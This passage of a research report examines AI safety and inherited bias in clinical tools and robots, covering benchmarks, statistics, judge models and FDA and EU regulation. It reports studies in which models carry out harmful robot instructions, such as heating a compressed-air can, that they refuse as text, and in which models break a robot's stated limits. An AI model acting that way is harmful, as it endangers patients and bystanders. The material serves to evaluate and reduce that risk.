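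*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a safety benchmark built partly from hospital injury reports. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images that come with a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest object it can lift. In the written scenarios, the leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average, but top models scored only 74 percent at judging whether an action would make things safer or more dangerous. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower in videos than in text. When asked to point to objects in an image that the robot could handle safely, models broke its stated limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases.

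Newer models have replaced those, and the benchmark now focuses more on actions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. According to Hansen and Xu, the tests also cover monitoring the robot's surroundings.

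A planner's good judgement in text may not carry over to its actions. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading general models on the same five harmful tasks, given as text requests and as robot instructions. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 percent of the text requests, but only 19 percent of the robot instructions when they saw camera images and controlled the position of a simulated gripper. On a real robot with the same kind of control, six of the models refused in 18 percent of 612 trials.

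Some of the models failed to recognise the objects, but that can't explain the whole gap. When a text prompt told the models that they controlled a robot and listed the objects on the table, they refused in 68 of 70 samples to plan how to put a lithium power bank in water. When they had the same list and controlled the simulated arm, they never refused. In the 174 runs where a model went along with the burner instruction, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models named these dangers in text.

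None of these models had been fine-tuned for robotics, so specialist training did not cause the drop. A tester who questions the base model in chat but watches the fine-tuned one move an arm could therefore blame fine-tuning for a difference caused by the switch to robot control. Where possible, both models should control the same robot through the same interface.

ASIMOV, HazardArena and the tasks used by Sun and colleagues mostly concern physical injury and damage, while RoboView-Bias tests the effects of colours and camera positions. A robot could do well on all of them and still treat people differently by gender, for example by always handing the clipboard to the man.

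### How many trials are enough?

A robot that passes 300 trials without a failure may still fail about 1 percent of the time. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the test leaves open at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

A robot that does 200 comparable tasks a day could therefore fail about twice a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 30 days, or 6,000 tasks, the tester would need about 18,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble the robot's real work, because a tester who repeats one scene with one wording 18,000 times learns little about how the robot behaves in other rooms or with other people.

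Small differences between groups take even more work to detect. Suppose a model misses a disease in a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another. For a test with a 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of patients needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a model misses a disease in 10 percent of patients in one group and 20 percent in another, about 200 patients per group are enough to detect the difference. If the rates are 10 and 12 percent, the test needs about 3,840 per group. Comparing seven groups with an eighth increases the risk of a false alarm, and a standard correction for this raises the 3,840 to about 6,100 per group, or roughly 49,000 patients in all. All of these patients must have the disease, because the test measures how often the model misses it.

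Counterfactual audits need far fewer cases because they compare each case with itself. If changing the patient's race alters 3 percent of decisions in one direction and 1 percent in the other, the net difference is again two points, but an audit can detect it with about 780 cases, each run in both versions. That is still more than twice the 352 hospital cases in the triage audit. If the model is unstable and the changes are 11 and 9 percent, detecting the same difference takes about 3,900 cases. Imaging audits usually need the larger separate groups, because a tester cannot easily change only the patient's age in an X-ray.

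### Can another model judge the answers?

Reading thousands of free-text answers is slow, so many researchers have an AI model label them. *FairLens* does this for its open-ended questions, and Sun and colleagues did it for their simulated trials. But the choice of labelling model can change the result.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee*, had three models, including MedGemma and another medical model, answer questions about mental health. Three other models (one of them also an answering model) labelled whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a doctor, or get laboratory tests or specialist care. The researchers measured how well the judges agreed with Cohen's kappa:

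κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa (κ) is needed because raw agreement can mislead. If two judges each say "no" to 98 percent of answers at random, they will agree about 96 percent of the time, but κ will be about 0. In the study, two judges similarly agreed on 97.6 percent of the labels for tests and specialist care, with a κ of 0.000. The average κ across all comparisons was 0.118, while a common minimum for human annotators is 0.60.

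Two judges, OLMo and Qwen, labelled the same answers and produced opposite results, both statistically significant. Patients who gave little detail in their messages were told to see a doctor more often than those who gave a lot, according to OLMo's labels, but less often according to Qwen's. The patient's sex and race made no significant difference to these treatment labels with any judge.

The judges had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and stronger models may agree more often. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. However, agreement is not enough, because judges trained on similar web data may share the bias that the test is meant to detect. Clinicians could label a sample of the answers without seeing the patients' race or sex, which would provide a check that does not depend on another model.

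## What risk remains in clinics and around robots, and how is it managed?

Some risk remains when a specialist model goes into use, because filtering and unlearning are incomplete and no test covers every situation. Nobody can yet reliably measure how much of that risk comes from content inherited from the base model. Developers rarely know what their base model was trained on, and most of the European rules that would require them to look for bias don't apply until 2027 or 2028. For now, patients and bystanders depend heavily on controls outside the model, such as doctors who check prescriptions and limits on a robot's force. These controls can catch a single obvious error but are poor at revealing a small, consistent difference in how a model treats two groups of people.

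### Severity and probability

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. According to SimplerQMS's *ISO 14971*, a guide to the standard, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after the manufacturer has applied its control measures. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains that the probability has two parts:

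probability of harm = chance that a hazardous situation arises × chance that it then leads to harm

A triage tool that rates a sick child as less urgent than she is creates a hazardous situation. This leads to harm only if nobody corrects the rating and she gets worse while she waits.

A manufacturer that judges the overall residual risk unacceptable has to add controls, change the device or restrict its use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* adds that if none of this is enough, the manufacturer must abandon the device. The manufacturer must also tell users about any significant risks that remain. Restricting use could deal with some inherited faults. For example, a manufacturer could sell a retinal model trained on few young eyes for use only in older patients. This would protect younger patients from the model's mistakes but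 leave them without the tool.

### Estimating the risk from a triage tool

In the triage audit described earlier, the fine-tuned Qwen model rated 4.0 percent of hospital cases as less urgent when they mentioned a high-income neighbourhood. Suppose a hospital used the model for 10,000 such children a year. About 400 would get a lower rating because of that detail, and the number of injuries would be

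injuries per year = 400 × share of lower ratings that are wrong × share of those that staff miss × share of missed cases in which the delay does harm

The audit does not supply any of the three shares, so the figures here are invented, though not absurd. If the shares were 25, 10 and 0.1 percent, the hospital would have one injury in a hundred years, but at 75, 50 and 5 percent it would have seven or eight a year. Severity is just as uncertain, since a delay could lead to anything from a longer wait to a death.

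It is also unclear how much of the 4.0 percent comes from an inherited association with wealth, because mentioning that the child arrived on a weekday lowered the rating even more often, in 6.5 percent of cases. The effect on the child is the same whatever the cause, but the developer needs to know the cause to choose a fix.

### Estimating the risk from a home robot

Suppose someone tells a household robot to take the blood pressure tablets to the patient, and there are two older people in the room, one of whom uses a wheelchair. ChatGPT-4o seemed to associate disability with needing care. A robot whose base model had learned the same association might take the tablets to the person in the wheelchair even if they were meant for the other person. The harm would depend on the drug and on whether the wrong person swallows it.

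At least one factor was measured for the triage tool, but nobody seems to have tested a fine-tuned VLA for this kind of association. It is also unknown how often people give such vague instructions and how often the wrong person would notice the mistake.

The official guidance on applying ISO 14971, which iTeh Standards' *Medical devices* summarises, covers risks whose probability nobody can estimate. A cautious manufacturer would judge such a risk by its severity alone, so in this case the robot should ask whose tablets they are before it moves. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary household robot, although it may not count as a medical device.

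### A base model the developer can't inspect

Device manufacturers may have little information about how a base model was trained and tested, what its limitations are or when it changes, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out. In *Safety challenges of AI in medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can remove all harmful content from the training data. They also note that hospitals often need to tune their own versions of a language model because developers update the general ones too slowly.

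Public documents help a little in assessing this risk. Google's technical report on MedGemma gives exact counts for its medical question sets and names WebLI as a source of the image encoder's web data. A hospital can learn from the report where the captions came from, but not what they contain about doctors and nurses. The model card for the robot planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 refers readers to its base model's card for known limitations, so a robot manufacturer worried about stereotypes has to start with a document about a general-purpose model.

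The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has raised the idea of a fuller disclosure, called a master file. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device manufacturers, lists what the file might contain, including where the training data came from, known failures in healthcare, test results for subgroups of patients and commitments to announce updates. The subgroup results would probably be more useful for assessing inherited bias than the data sources, because knowing where data came from reveals little about what a model learned from it.

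The file would be voluntary and confidential. A device manufacturer could refer to it with the owner's permission, but independent researchers would not see it. The FDA acknowledges that base-model developers have little incentive to take part.

A base model can also change after a device is on sale. The FDA has asked how manufacturers might detect this, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as options. Innolitics advises manufacturers to agree with the supplier on a fixed version and on notice of any change, and has also proposed rerunning the same performance test every night.

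A nightly test should catch a sudden fall in accuracy. It would catch a new stereotype only if it included matched pairs of cases that differ in, say, the patient's race, and detecting a small bias could take hundreds of pairs.

### What the FDA asks about pretrained models

The FDA regulates medical devices, not the base models inside them. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use models such as chatbots. According to Covington, the paper's approach requires the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device. This makes sense, because a device's behaviour also depends on its fine-tuning, prompts and filters. But a manufacturer could meet the requirement without finding out whether a fault came from pretraining.

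According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA might rank risks by considering how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output are. Tools for patients may be riskier than tools for doctors, because patients are less able to check an answer. A tool that decides how urgently someone needs care can do harm by sending too many people to the emergency department as well as too few. The suggested tests include one for performance across patient groups.

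The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because it would save manufacturers money. Monitoring after launch would also help detect inherited bias, because finding a small difference between groups can take tens of thousands of patients, which few studies could recruit before a launch. But the group for which the device works less well would be exposed to its errors while the data came in. The difference would also go undetected unless hospitals recorded each patient's outcome and group.

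None of this is binding, and the FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500 comments, with competing views on what it should do.

Existing guidance doesn't settle the matter either. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device, then make those changes without a new application if it stays safe and effective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025, but the guidance is nonbinding.

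In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, including transparency and bias. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency still planned to issue a final version. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said that the training data for all AI algorithms must reflect the patients they are meant for. A base model trained on billions of web pages can hardly meet that requirement literally, so in practice the requirement probably applies to the specialist data.

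### What European law asks, and when

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including that developers look for harmful biases and correct them. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That regulation also changed the rules for machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the date when the new Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive.

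| Requirements | Example | Date they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Factory robots | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | Medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | A vision system that detects people near a machine | By 2 August 2028 |

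As of December 2026, none of these requirements applies yet. However, since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and most must also give technical information to companies that build on their models. A summary of sources is useful, but it is unlikely to reveal stereotypes in the content.

The July 2026 law also makes it easier to test for bias. It lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they follow strict safeguards. Many medical archives lack this information, so the permission helps only with those that have it.

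A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new AI Act requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Replacing the base model might well count as a significant change, so some manufacturers could have a reason to keep an old base model even when a less biased one is available.

For robots, much depends on what counts as a safety component. The revised definition covers parts meant to prevent or reduce danger, and parts whose failure would endanger people or property. An anti-collision system clearly qualifies, but a model that decides whom to serve first may not, unless a wrong choice could hurt someone. If it does not qualify, a robot that always serves the man first could meet every safety requirement for machines. EUROGIP expects the practical effect to depend on the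 requirements that the European Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation, which does not yet have harmonised standards for AI.

### Limiting what the model can do

A developer can reduce the harm from inherited content by giving the model few ways to act on it. One example is UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to McGuireWoods, the company calls it the first FDA-cleared software in which patients talk to a large language model. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model, but it describes an app that collects blood sugar readings and symptoms by voice or text, and a separate program that calculates the dose.

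A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rule for adjusting them. The language model should not be able to change that rule, whatever it learned about diabetes from the web. But it could still record a reading wrongly. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the program will apply the clinician's rule to the wrong number. Such mistakes might be more common for people with certain accents, but the maximum dose would limit the harm.

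The FDA also approved a plan for future changes to UpDoc, such as adding languages or new brands of insulin. The listed changes do not include replacing the language model, and every change must leave the dosing logic unchanged.

Robots can have physical limits that work in a similar way. The energy of a moving arm is

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Limits on speed and force make a collision less severe whether a robot arm moved because of a stereotype, a bad demonstration or a loose cable. An arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms has 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, but only 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. These limits don't prevent a robot from slowly and gently handing a knife to a toddler. International standards such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots also deal mainly with physical dangers, so they are unlikely to catch unequal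 treatment that injures nobody.

A stop button can interrupt a dangerous action if someone notices the danger in time. It is less useful when the danger is invisible, as when a cleaning robot mixes bleach with vinegar. Automatic checks can react faster than people, but Li and colleagues warn that any delay they add may make even a correct decision too late, because some situations leave only milliseconds to act. A robot's movement can't be undone, whereas a chatbot's developer can withhold a harmful answer before anyone reads it.

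### Doctors as a check in Utah

Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, as part of a Utah test of prescribing with less physician oversight. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could renew that class alone. After that, about 10 percent of prescriptions go to a random safety review.

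This should catch common errors quickly, but rare ones could slip through. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, the first 250 have only a 22 percent chance of including one. The next 10,000 renewals would include about ten dangerous ones, and the 10 percent sample would contain one of them on average. The sample would have a 35 percent chance of containing none, and a reviewer could still miss the error in a sampled case.

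In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the 14 board members had signed the board's letter. The state describes such pilots as 12-month tests, not endorsements of the technology.

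An AI that issued new prescriptions would have more room for biased choices than one that only renews them. If it treated acne and could choose only from a short list of creams, the list would limit the harm from a wrong choice. A physician who reviewed the prescriptions could catch individual mistakes, such as a cream that contains something the patient is allergic to.

But a short list and a physician's review are poor ways to detect a pattern across patients. Suppose the AI gave a stronger treatment to 60 percent of white patients and 50 percent of Black patients with equally severe acne. Each prescription might look reasonable on its own. Detecting the difference would take about 385 patients in each group, so a review of the first 250 prescriptions, as in the Doctronic pilot, would be far too small.

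The company could also run a counterfactual audit of several hundred past cases. This would cost little, put no patients at extra risk, and check for the kind of bias that case-by-case review tends to miss.

### Has pretraining content already hurt someone?

None of the studies described so far documents an injury to a patient or bystander that anyone traced to a model's pretraining. Nearly all are experiments, simulations or tests on past records. Incident databases and news reports may contain cases that these studies do not cover, so the absence of such injuries from the studies is only weak evidence that none has happened.

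Even a good reporting system could easily miss the cause. Staff report an incident when they notice something went wrong. A report might say that a child waited too long after a triage tool gave her a low rating, but nothing in that event would point to a web page the base model was trained on years earlier. Biased treatment is even harder to notice, because a patient who gets slightly weaker pain relief does not know what someone else would have received.

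The AI Act's high-risk rules include duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, and the European Commission must extend these duties to machines. To trace a reported harm to pretraining, investigators would also need the exact input and the version of the model that processed it. They could then compare how the specialist model and its base model respond to that input. They can't make this comparison if the supplier has replaced the base model and kept no copy.
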